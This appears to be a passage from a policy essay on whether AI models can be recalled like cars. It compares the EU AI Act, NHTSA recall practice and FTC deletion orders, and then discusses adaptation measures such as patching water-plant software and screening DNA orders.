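The EU's AI Act separates recall from withdrawal. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The current text of *Article 3* retains both definitions after the 2026 amendments.

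A suspension is temporary and leaves the model intact, while a repair changes the model or its filters so that people can keep using it. If the water-plant model were closed, its developer could repair it by adding a filter, or recall it by switching the service off for good, which would disable it for every deployer. With published weights, deleting the download page would only be a withdrawal.

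The Act's definition of recall is easy to satisfy. A measure only has to aim at getting systems back, so a recall that recovered almost nothing would still count. The definition is also narrow, and seems to leave out a copy on a hobbyist's laptop, because under the same article someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer. It also refers to AI systems, which the Act defines separately from general-purpose models. Article 93 still lets the Commission request the recall of a model, but the definitions don't explain what that would involve.

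*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act expressly tells authorities to take measures such as recall only after a serious incident with a high-risk system. If the incident involves a model with systemic risk instead, the provider has to propose what regulators should do, and the Commission decides whether to act.

### How US car recalls work

A recall system needs a standard for what counts as a defect, a record of where the products are, someone with a duty to act, a remedy, an authority that can compel action, and notice to the public. Car recalls in the United States have all six. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees them.

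A car needs a recall, even if nobody has been hurt, when it breaks a federal safety rule or has a defect that creates what the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls an "unreasonable safety risk".

According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a vehicle's manufacturer must report a defect to the agency and offer a free remedy. It must write to owners within 60 days, even if the repair isn't ready, and then report its progress for eight quarters and three further years. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, the Secretary of Transportation can decide that there is one.

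That power matters most for large recalls. Figures in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) show that the agency influenced 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, but those covered about half of the 31 million vehicles and pieces of equipment recalled.

Manufacturers find owners mostly by buying registration records that originate with the states. Even so, many recalled cars never get repaired. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that an average of 65.8% of vehicles were repaired in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is around 87% for vehicles up to three years old, because their owners still go to the dealer who sold them the car. Older cars change hands, and recall letters go to people who no longer own them.

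The official rate also leaves out cars that nobody can repair. If a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars, 100 of which have been scrapped or exported, and repairs 600, its completion rate is 67% instead of 60%.

Recalls work less well for products without good ownership records. Between 2021 and 2024, yearly recall completion rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment ranged from 5.3% to 57.3%, and all but one were below 40%. NHTSA says these rates are lower than those for cars mainly because states register cars, which makes their owners easier to find.

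Recalls can be incomplete even when records exist. The largest recall in US history involved Takata airbags that could explode and throw shrapnel into the car. Up to 30% of the affected vehicles were unreachable, and NHTSA has no power to make an owner accept a repair. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and reached a recall completion rate of 99.9%.

### The same conditions for AI

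The table compares three ways of supplying an AI model with the six conditions.

| Condition | Closed model | Closed model inside other firms' products | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for a defect | None agreed, but a law could set one | None agreed, but a law could set one | None agreed, but a law could set one |
| Record of copies | Developer has it | Each firm knows only its own customers | Impossible once people pass copies on |
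| Somebody with a duty to act | Developer, where the law provides for it | Developer and product makers, where the law provides for it | Developer and hosting companies could have duties, but nobody can enforce one on an unknown owner |
| Remedy | New filter, earlier version or shutdown | The same, but customers' products may stop working | Corrected version, if the owner installs it |
| Authority that can compel | EU and China; the US has no law written for this | The same | Only over people and firms it can find |
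| Notice to the public | Easy, though often not required | Every firm has to pass it on | Possible, but it also alerts attackers |

A closed model is physically easier to recall than a car, because the developer can disable it everywhere within hours. Carmakers can similarly fix some faults remotely. In each year from 2021 to 2025, they used software updates sent over the internet to fully or partly fix about 2 million to 6.8 million recalled vehicles. Some of the recalls NHTSA lists involve AI. Since 2022, the driverless-car companies Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox have all recalled automated driving systems.

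Closed chatbots lack the legal half of this arrangement. Nobody has defined a defective model, and defects are harder to define in models than in brakes. A model that writes attack code is doing what its user asked, so its developer could say it isn't faulty. The AI Act defines a "serious incident", which includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But that definition applies after the harm has happened, while a carmaker has to act on a defect that could cause harm.

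A legislature could fix this without new technology. It could count a model as defective if, for example, an ordinary user can get substantially more help with a serious attack from it than from other available tools. Anthropic's criteria for grading bypasses would be a reasonable starting point, as long as somebody other than the developer applied them. The law could also require public notice within a few days of any safety correction, and let an agency order corrections.

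### A faulty model inside somebody else's product

The Takata recall is a useful comparison for a closed model built into other companies' products. Takata made the airbags, but the carmakers knew who had bought the cars. Similarly, the developer of the model behind the hospital's dosing assistant knows which software company uses it. The software company knows the hospital, and only the hospital knows which patients received the wrong dose.

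The developer can correct the model alone, but the warning has to pass through every firm in the chain. If nine out of ten notices get through at each of three steps, from developer to software company to hospital to ward staff, only 73% reach the ward. A law could require each firm to keep a list of its business customers, forward safety notices within a fixed time and report how many customers confirmed receipt.

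Fixing the model also doesn't correct the answers it has already given. If the assistant left out the kidney warning for a week, patients may still have prescriptions based on its bad advice. The hospital has to search its own records for them, much as a supermarket has to remove contaminated food from its shelves even after the factory has cleaned its machines. The hospital can do this only if the notice gives the dates of the fault and somebody kept the assistant's answers.

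Shutting down the model can also hurt people who depend on it. Car owners can often keep driving while they wait for a part, although some recall notices tell them not to. A recall notice for a model should likewise distinguish faults that require customers to stop using it at once from faults they can work around, for instance by having a pharmacist check every dose for kidney patients.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

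When a model's weights are published, the first part of a recall system to fail is the record of who has copies. A government could require people to identify themselves before downloading a model, as Toh and Jain propose for some moderately capable models. But the record would list only the people who downloaded the file from the official site, and any of them could 
copy it onto a memory stick for a friend, which a car's owner can't do with a car. Toh and Jain note that each time somebody modifies a model and uploads it again, it gets harder to tell where it came from and who is accountable.

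The remedy would fail even with better records, because an attacker doesn't want a safer model in the way that most car owners want working brakes. Suppose a million people own a car with a fault that kills 100 drivers a year. If two-thirds of the owners get the repair, the deaths fall to about 33. Now suppose a million people have a copy of the water-plant model and 50 of them intend to use it for an attack. If two-thirds of the million install the correction, all 50 attackers probably still have an uncorrected copy, since they are the people least likely to install it. Even Australia's completion rate would leave 1,000 uncorrected copies, which could include all 50 of the attackers' copies.

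Publicizing a recall can also make things worse. Researchers on the Takata airbag recall found that owners responded better to words like "kill" and "explode" than to "defective". A notice that version 3 of a model can help poison a town's water would probably also get attention, including from people who hadn't known about version 3 and would want a copy for that purpose.

To recall an AI model that people have already downloaded, a government would have to inspect private computers and delete files from them in every country where somebody might have a copy. No agency could do this, and an agency with that much power would be alarming. Encrypted weights might one day make recall possible.

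This also undermines the comparison with cars that people sometimes use to argue against approving AI before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains that NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before companies build them, but may order or encourage a recall afterwards. That is tolerable because the manufacturer can repair most dangerous cars later. The case for an outside check before release is stronger for a model with published weights.

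### A partial recall for honest owners

An institution could still do a lot for people who want the correction. Some faults, such as a weakness that lets strangers hijack an office assistant, mainly endanger the model's owner. A recall that reached two-thirds of those owners would prevent much of the harm, as it does with cars.

Car recalls suggest some ways to reach people who use a released AI system. NHTSA reports that repair rates were two to three times higher when state vehicle departments sent the letters than with manufacturers' notices alone, because people trusted the sender. In Virginia, emails to toll-road customers had rates eight to ten times higher than other methods. Some newer cars show the recall on the dashboard, and the message returns every seven days unless the driver dismisses it.

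A public body could keep a list of faulty model versions, identified by their hashes. The programs that people use to run models could check the list at start-up and display a warning. An attacker could turn the check off, and it would miss altered copies, so the list wouldn't prevent misuse. But a small water utility with one IT technician would find out about the fault without following the developer's announcements.

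### Orders to delete a model

The closest thing the United States has to a forced recall of an AI model is an order to delete it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes made companies delete models they built with data they had obtained or used wrongly.

In one case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about face recognition and broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology. A settlement that became final in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos it had wrongly kept and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with most of what it had gained from them.

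A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went slightly further. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers thousands of times. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to delete theirs.

Telling known business partners to delete their copies is about as far as this remedy can go. An FTC order binds the company it is issued against and those acting with it, but not a stranger who downloaded a file from a public website. If Everalbum had published its face recognition model, the order would have made the company destroy its own copy but left everyone else's intact. Destroying the developer's copy of a dangerous open-weight model could even be harmful, because the developer needs it to test a correction.

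The FTC's reason for acting also doesn't apply to most dangerous models. Everalbum's offence was how it treated its users and their data. A developer could train the water-plant model only on data it had the right to use, and the model would be just as dangerous.

### Protecting the target

If nobody can take a capability back, the remaining option is to reduce the harm it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and compares it with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also build flood defences because some warming will happen anyway.

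They describe harm from AI as a chain. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, a person uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and acts later, in three ways:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or more costly to attempt.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
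- **Remedy** reduces the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

For the water plants, avoidance could mean disconnecting control systems from the internet and prosecuting attackers. Defence includes repairing the flaws in the control software. Remedy includes having staff who can run the pumps by hand, keeping a reserve of clean water and compensating anyone who falls ill.

The three measures work best together because their effects multiply. Suppose attackers would try ten attacks a year, one in five would succeed, and each success would cost $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Halving only the number of attempts cuts it to $50 million. Halving the success rate and the cost of each success as well cuts it to $12.5 million.

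Repairing the equipment under attack also restores much of what makes car recalls work. When the maker of the control software releases a repair, it usually knows which plants bought the software, and the plants want the repair, whereas the most dangerous users of an AI model would refuse a recall of the model.

Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They don't claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. They warn that AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond. Society took decades to act on smoking, for example, after people widely understood its dangers.

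Tse and colleagues apply a similar idea to decisions about publishing weights. In their framework, the danger a model creates depends on its capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions of its release. Society's resilience determines how much of that danger is acceptable. They note that open-weight releases can strengthen resilience, but that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain new capabilities. A developer should therefore count only defences already in place. For example, a developer deciding whether to publish a model that can exploit a flaw in water plants' systems shouldn't count a patch that most plants haven't installed.

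### Early access for defenders

Defenders can get ahead of attackers if they receive a powerful model first. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues recommended giving them this early access, reasoning that the best systems could find and repair flaws before widely available ones could exploit them. Anthropic has since done something similar with Mythos 5, as has Z.AI with GLM-5.3.

AI can already do part of the repair work. In a contest that ended in August 2025, run by the US military research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since, and newer ones have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold. But finding flaws has become much easier than getting rid of them, because somebody still has to check that each repair doesn't break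 anything and then get customers to install it.

How much defenders can do before open-weight models catch up depends on both steps. The table uses the earlier example of a closed model, released in January, that can find flaws in water-plant software, with the software's maker getting access on the first day. It shows the share of plants still unprotected when an open-weight model with the same ability appears, at either end of AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months. All the figures except the gap are invented.

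| Repair ready after | Share of remaining plants that install it each month | Still unprotected after 4 months | Still unprotected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 80% | 41% |
| 1 month | 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 3 months | 40% | 60% | 13% |
| 1 month | 40% | 22% | 5% |

If the gap is four months, writing the repair sooner helps more than installing it faster, but if the gap is seven months, the reverse is true. Early access mostly speeds up writing the repair. How fast plants install it depends on whether they have staff who can do the work and equipment that will accept the repair, and an AI developer can do little about either.

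A developer could gain more time by giving defenders access before it sells the model to anyone else. Two extra months would lengthen a four-month gap to six, and in the slowest case the share of unprotected plants would fall from 80% to 51%. The developer would lose two months of sales, but withdrawing the model later would cost it much more.

Giving more defenders access also increases the chance of a leak. If each partner had a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 partners and 55% with 160. Outsiders did get into a restricted Mythos model in April. It therefore makes sense to start with companies whose software many others use. For example, one maker of control systems can protect thousands of water plants that never need access to the model.

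Such a programme can also fail if governments don't take it into account, as the June order against Anthropic showed. A future order should exempt vetted defenders unless they are the source of the danger.

### Screening DNA orders

Patching doesn't help against a biological virus, but someone who wants to build one needs more than a model's instructions. They may need to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity before shipping. In Bernardi's terms, this screening is avoidance, because it denies the attacker a resource. Screening works the same way whether the instructions came from a closed model, an altered copy or a textbook.

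Tse and colleagues include mandatory checks by DNA providers among the measures that make society more resilient. They are right that the checks should be mandatory, because screening costs money and a company that skips it can undercut the others. A national law also needs to cover imports, or an attacker can order DNA from abroad.

AI can weaken this defence as well. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and after the makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is a good example of the cycle Bernardi and colleagues describe, but the software still missed about 3%, so screening can't be the only protection. An attacker may also be able to split an order between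 several companies so that no single company notices, or make the DNA on their own machine.

Screening DNA orders is still unusually worthwhile because it doesn't depend on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. A lag of a few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, but long enough for existing DNA companies to update their software.

### Who should organise this work and pay for it

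Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation. *Beyond the Binary* assigns investment in resilience to governments, security agencies and public institutions. Neither settles how much each funder should pay. If a water company, a software maker and a developer can each wait for the others to pay, probably none of them will.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists stronger critical infrastructure and better capacity to respond to new threats among the main ways to build resilience. Governments are the natural organisers of this work because they already regulate water, power and hospitals, and they get early information from their testing institutes, as with Kimi K3. If a test finds that a model has a new ability to attack industrial equipment, the institutes should tell the regulators of that equipment the same day, with enough detail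 for its makers to start on repairs. The regulators can then set a deadline for installing the repairs and publish how many plants have met it, as NHTSA does for cars.

Deciding who should pay is harder. In a car recall, the manufacturer pays for the repair because it made the defect. A water plant could fairly ask AI developers to pay for protection it didn't need before their models existed. Developers could reply that the flaws were in the plant's software all along. Both are right, so it seems reasonable for them to share the cost.

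Suppose protecting 5,000 water plants costs $20,000 each, or $100 million in total. A 0.1% charge on $100 billion of AI revenue would cover that at little burden to developers. But a charge on revenue would miss companies that give their model weights away, and a charge on the computing power used for training would miss companies based abroad, so general taxation would have to cover the gap. Public funding is reasonable because a repaired water plant is also safer from foreign governments, stolen models and attackers who don't use AI.

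The companies that make the plants' software should pay for writing the repairs, as carmakers pay for recalls, since the flaws are theirs and one repair serves every customer. Public money should go mainly to plants that can't afford to install the repairs. Some of those plants run equipment too old to accept any repair, and replacing it could take years. Until then, the cheapest protection may be to disconnect the equipment from the internet and pay somebody to operate it on site.
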